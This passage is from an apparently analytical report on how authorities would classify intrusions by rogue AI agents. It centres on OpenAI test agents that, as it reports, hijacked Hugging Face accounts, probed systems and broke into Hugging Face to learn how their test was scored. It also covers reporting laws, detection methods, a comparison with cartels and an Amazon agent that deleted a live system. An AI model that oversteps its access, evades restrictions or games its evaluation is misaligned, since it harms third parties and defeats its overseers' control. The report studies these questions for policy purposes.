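OpenAI also promised to change how it handles such reports. Its new procedure will set out who can pause a test and which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, including attempts to get around restrictions and unauthorized coordination between agents. In principle, this would have covered both the sighting in May and the alert of 27 June. Its success will depend on staff being willing to stop an expensive run before anyone outside the company is hurt.

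### Break-ins during tests at Anthropic and Meta

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had hacked real systems during testing before release, Axios reported. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted other developers either to search their records for break-ins their monitoring had missed, or to disclose break-ins they already knew about but had been slow to make public.

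The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted other developers either to search their records and find break-ins their monitoring had missed, or to report break-ins they already knew about but had been slow to make public.

### Incidents that outsiders found first

More evidence about OpenAI's agents emerged after the company's technical report. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Bielefeld, Germany, found evidence that the agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts as early as 13 May and used them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. According to a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were testing the network for ways in, but found no sign that the agents had succeeded.

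OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event. Its technical report describes an agent using someone else's Hugging Face credential that day to look for a missing file. The researchers told Reuters that the probing seemed to go beyond that description. The two accounts may well concern the same episode, though the researchers describe it as a search for weaknesses.

Wiedermann-Moeller argued that catching the agents in May could have prevented the July attack. That is plausible, but it assumes OpenAI would have responded more strongly to agents misusing a few accounts than it did to the takeover of its own server.

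Outside researchers also linked OpenAI's agents to activity on a dormant German wiki and on RubyGems, a public library of software packages. OpenAI acknowledged some of these incidents only after others had reported them. Two people familiar with the RubyGems case told Reuters that OpenAI's employees did not realize at first that its AI was responsible.

In the July attack, the agents used an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, as a base for attacking Hugging Face. Modal said its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". This was true of Modal's own systems, but the agents had taken control of the customer's application. A count of incidents based on platforms' own statements would miss this break-in.

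## Whether rogue AI activity would be filed as ordinary cybercrime

PolitiFact (2026) reported that Hugging Face alerted the FBI when it detected the July 2026 break-in. The case was a computer crime by an unknown offender until 20 July, when OpenAI linked the attack to its own test. Without that link, investigators might still be looking for a human hacker.

That is a single case, and the mistake lasted only days. Whether the next case would follow the same course depends mostly on what investigators have to prove and what developers have to report.

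### From intrusion to unsolved case

Most intrusions by AI systems probably have a person behind them, though nobody has published a reliable count. People chose the targets in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) cites a lone operator who used commercial AI tools to break into several Mexican government bodies.

UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) describes a less clear case, in which an agent, after a single human prompt, compared possible targets, searched for recent attack code and launched exploits. If the prompt asked for an attack, the campaign was AI-assisted cybercrime, even though the agent chose the victims.

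Investigators who expect to find a person will therefore usually be right. They also need a person to prosecute, because a criminal court cannot convict software. Victims report break-ins to the police and to cyber agencies, whose most urgent job is to help remove the intruder. If no suspect turns up, the case stays open against an unknown offender, and the file for an AI acting on its own would look much the same as one for a hacker who covered his tracks.

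Technical traces may also become less useful for identifying attackers. Analysts often recognize hacking groups by their habitual methods, but *Synthetic APTs* (2026) argues that attackers who use the same AI agents will leave similar traces. If analysts cannot tell two spy agencies apart because both use the same agents, they will also struggle to tell either agency from an AI agent that no one directed to attack.

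All of this assumes that nobody corrects the file later. OpenAI did so in July, but largely by luck.

### Who has made the argument

Several people have made parts of this argument. Werner argued in a trade press article, *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, that the usual idea of an AI-powered attack as a person using AI tools was out of date. Chocron and colleagues explained why victims cannot trace an agent to its operator. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, called AI agents a new type of threat actor that could differ from criminal groups and states in speed, scale and scope. They published it less than three weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, and noted that nobody had yet confirmed a real case on which to test their methods.

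Bollinger and colleagues mention criminal organizations only in passing. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, which studies Haiti's gangs, has written about AI making cybercriminals more capable, which is a different subject. No published work appears to compare rogue AI with cartels and gangs to examine whether officials would misfile it for similar reasons. The comparison is therefore this report's own, and specialists in either field might find faults in it.

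### What US computer-crime law looks for

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, requires proof that the defendant acted knowingly or, for some offences, intentionally. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's advisory, applies it to three situations:

- A user tells an agent to break into a system. The agent is a tool, and the user is responsible.
- A user gives a capable agent a vague goal, and it breaks into a system along the way. A court would have to decide whether he could foresee this well enough to count as knowing. Deliberately avoiding the facts can count as knowledge.
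- An agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator anticipated or authorized. The act may prohibit the intrusion, but prosecutors would struggle to find anyone with the necessary intent.

As of July 2026 no court had decided a criminal case of this kind.

The last situation covers fewer cases than it seems to. Alston & Bird note that ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could change the analysis, and OpenAI had run its test without some safeguards after earlier signs of trouble. But this does not come close to proving that anyone at the company knew its agents would attack Hugging Face.

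Civil courts have more latitude than criminal courts to address AI activity. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser agent used customers' passwords to shop on Amazon after Amazon had withdrawn permission. The judge applied existing computer-access law and granted a preliminary injunction, which is on hold during an appeal. California has passed a law that generally prevents defendants from avoiding civil liability solely because an AI system acted autonomously.

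The best evidence that officials would use cybercrime law is an executive order of June 2026. It told the Justice Department to prioritise enforcing existing hacking laws against AI-enabled intrusions, including the activity of autonomous agents. The order did not create a new offence or change what prosecutors must prove.

### What the reporting rules ask

Other rules require AI developers to report serious accidents. None of them has a simple box for "no human was in control".

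| Rule | Who must report | How fast | Would it record that no human was in control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US computer-crime law | Nobody | No deadline | Only if it came out in a case |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only if the developer wrote it in the description |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of the largest models | 72 hours | Only if the developer wrote it in the description |
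| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach | Possibly, in the account of causes |
| OECD incident monitor | Nobody | No deadline | No category for it |

California's law comes closest to describing rogue AI activity. *California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's database of AI laws, lists cyberattacks by a model with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" among the catastrophic risks. But a risk is catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury.

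The Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody and is not known to have cost close to a billion dollars. It could still qualify under another clause, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. That clause excludes tests designed to elicit such deception, and lawyers could argue over whether the exclusion applies to ExploitGym, which was designed to elicit hacking but not an escape from the test.

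A California report has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer could mention that no human gave the order but doesn't have to. Members of the public can also file reports, so Hugging Face could have filed one. The state's emergency office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the first anonymized summary is not due until January 2027.

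A more basic weakness of the deadline is that the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. The OpenAI staff who traced the 27 June alert to a test did not think they had discovered an incident. A developer that misreads the evidence can therefore miss the deadline without knowing that it applies.

New York's law requires the same four items, according to IRMI, and they go to the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Davis Polk. Accounts from December 2025 differ on when the 72 hours begin. Under the governor's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), they begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that a reasonable belief is enough. The second version would be much better for this purpose,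 because a company could not postpone the deadline by delaying its determination.

In Europe, developers can follow the code of practice or show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026. Developers that sign the code must report even a reasonable suspicion that their model disrupted critical infrastructure, according to ALLAI (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins complained that the code does not settle what makes an incident serious. The act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it might not cover the unreleased model that did most of the work in July.

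The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor that compiles incidents from news articles. Its entry *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* attributes the breach to the AI system's "malfunction or misuse". This leaves open whether a person was behind the attack, since misuse would mean that someone was and malfunction might mean that nobody was. That was reasonable while nobody knew the answer, but the entry's categories cover the industry, the type of harm and the severity, and none of them would show the answer once it was known.

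An intrusion by a rogue AI agent could produce both a police file with no suspect and a safety report that names the developer. California lets its officials pass safety reports to the federal government, but the law does not require anyone to match them with unsolved intrusions.

### Five cases in a thousand

If police searched their unsolved cases for rogue AI, they would be looking for something rare with an imperfect test. The numbers here are invented because nobody knows the real ones.

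In a hypothetical year, AI systems carry out 1,000 intrusions, five of which no human directed. A test catches 80 percent of those five and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 995.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human director | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Human director | About 50 | About 945 | 995 |

Only four of the 54 flags are correct, so an agency that announced a rogue AI every time the test flagged one would be wrong about 93 percent of the time.

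A more sensitive test would barely help, since even if it caught all five cases, only about 9 percent of its flags would be right. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to 0.5 percent would help far more. It would leave about five false alarms, and about 45 percent of the flags would be right. Investigators should therefore put more effort into ruling out a human director than into collecting further signs of autonomy.

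The result also depends on how common rogue activity is. If 50 of the 1,000 intrusions had no one directing them, about 46 percent of those the original test flagged would be rogue. A test that is nearly useless now could therefore become useful if rogue activity became more common, even if the test itself did not improve.

The signs that outsiders can see do not reliably rule out a person behind an attack. The experts whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed favoured two signs: an agent doing far more than its task requires, and an agent applying great skill to a trivial goal. The second fits the July attack well, since the agents broke into a company to learn how a test was scored. But Hugging Face did not know the agents' goal, so it could not have seen the mismatch. Bollinger and colleagues give little weight to activity at inhuman speed or at all hours, because it is easy to imitate.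 An agent working for a criminal could also operate at all hours.

### What developers' logs could settle

A developer's records can show what instructions an agent received. If developers checked all 54 flagged cases and correctly cleared 95 percent of the false alarms, two or three false alarms would remain alongside the four real cases, so about 60 percent of the remaining flags would be correct.

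The difficulty is finding the right records. Chocron and colleagues propose that an authorized body, such as a law enforcement agency, plant a distinctive phrase in something the agent is about to read. The phrase could be a made-up reference code in a support message. The body then asks the company that hosts the model to search its logs from that short period for the phrase. In their tests, this worked almost perfectly when the operator was not trying to evade it. A more elaborate version hides the signal in information the agent needs for its task, and it remained effective even when operators tried to evade it.

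This method identifies an account, but someone still has to read the log to see what the account holder asked for. It works only while the agent is active and reading, and it cannot identify people who run open-weight models on their own machines. If half of the false alarms in the example came from such machines, 25 flags could not be checked against a developer's log.

Developers also have an interest in the answer, because a company that finds no human attacker in its logs may be admitting that it lost control of its own system. Bollinger and colleagues therefore want independent monitors funded from outside the industry, with formal data-sharing arrangements with companies. They point to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which searched more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts of AI conversations and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between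 October 2025 and March 2026. Outsiders can therefore find troubling behaviour without a developer's help. But people choose which conversations to share, and a transcript of a chatbot misleading its user is very different from evidence of who ordered a break-in.

### How far the comparison with armed groups goes

The Zetas case and the July attack are most alike in that no single body saw the whole problem. Mexico's municipal police, federal prosecutors and army each knew something about the Zetas, and Hugging Face, OpenAI and the FBI each held only part of the evidence about the attack.

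Officials also judged incidents one at a time. OpenAI's staff handled the June alert and the July server crash as separate problems, much as police can investigate a series of murders without asking who controls the city. In both settings, the people with the best evidence could have reasons to prefer the less serious explanation. A bribed commander wanted to keep his income. Even an honest developer may be slow to stop his own expensive experiment, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI was corrupt.

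The Zetas took years to become a danger to the state, whereas OpenAI's agents went from gaining internet access to breaking into another company in less than a week. Recognising the threat within two months would have been very fast in Tamaulipas, but could be far too slow for an AI system.

Cartels have to recruit and train their gunmen, but anyone with enough computers can run a thousand copies of the same AI model. Copying also makes it easier for a developer to respond, because it can shut down every copy it runs, while no Mexican president could do the same to the Zetas. The developer loses this advantage if the model's files leak or if it has published them.

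Rogue agents hold no territory, and the public cannot see them working inside a company's servers. By contrast, officials in San Salvador could have noticed the gangs' checkpoints, and shopkeepers in Michoacán knew whom they were paying. The agents also do not govern anyone, so the July attack was not an insurgency even under the broad military definition. The law of war addresses groups of people who can understand its rules and answer for breaking them, so it does not cover AI agents, even if about 700 of them coordinating through a message board might look like an organized armed group.

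The last and most encouraging difference is that developers may have a nearly complete record of what their agents were told. Nobody kept such a record of what cartel leaders told their gunmen, so Mexican officials often had to infer who gave an order. With a rogue agent, the decisive evidence may already be on a company's computers, but somebody has to ask for it and the company has to look.

The comparison therefore supports a fairly narrow warning that institutions can misclassify a new problem when each sees only part of it. It gives no reason to expect AI agents to behave like gangs.

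### The case for leaving it to cyber responders

Cyber responders can do most of the urgent work without knowing who the intruder is, as Hugging Face did. Ordinary good security settings stopped the campaign that UT Austin RSOC described, in which the agent chose its own targets. Experts quoted by CTV News in an article on rogue AI also recommended familiar precautions, such as patching software and monitoring AI agents at work. The article describes AI as "a program being orchestrated by a human", which fits most attacks responders will see, though not the July attack.

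Many failures by AI agents are not attacks. Bollinger and colleagues describe an Amazon coding agent that received a routine repair task in December 2025 and deleted a live system to rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage. The company needed engineers, not soldiers or spies, to restore the service and work out why the agent had permission to delete it.

Cyber responders are less suited to working out what else the same model might do. Removing the intruder from Hugging Face did not stop the test at OpenAI. Responders therefore need a quick way to reach developers, which does not require new powers over the public.

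### The cost of declaring a wider threat

A premature announcement could be dangerous if it named the wrong culprit. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, an exercise by the research organization RAND. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and about 50 officials, former officials and analysts had to advise the president.

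Their advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread. They thought the United States could not do both. Washington could end up asking its attacker for help if it wrongly blamed a rogue AI, or turn an accident into a military crisis if it wrongly blamed China.

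Participants also identified steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. When the culprit is uncertain, these steps are more suitable than a declaration. The exercise provides little evidence of how likely such a crisis is, because RAND wrote the rogue AI into the scenario.

RAND had also urged American lawmakers in March 2025 to plan for AI that becomes "an independent actor on the global stage", according to The Washington Times (2025). Such planning is sensible, but the failed-state dispute of 2009 shows how easily news reports can present a planner's worst case as a forecast.

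A wider threat would also justify wider powers. Smith and colleagues' participants considered shutting down vulnerable infrastructure, and some thought civilians might need to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others pointed out that this could wreck equipment needed for recovery. If intelligence agencies took over, developers might have to keep their findings secret from the victims. The US government gained powers by listing cartels as terrorists, but it is less clear that it learned more as a result. The same could happen with rogue AI.

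The "rogue AI" label would be useful to criminals too. A spy agency could make its AI agents appear to be acting on their own, and a careless company could blame its model.

A much easier step would be to add a question to existing police and safety forms asking whether a person directed the AI system. The forms would allow "unknown" as an answer. Hugging Face could have ticked "unknown" on 16 July, and OpenAI could have changed it to "no" after reading its logs. Some companies would tick "unknown" to avoid embarrassment, but investigators would still have a list of cases to check against developers' records. They could start using it without first deciding whether AI had become a threat to the state.
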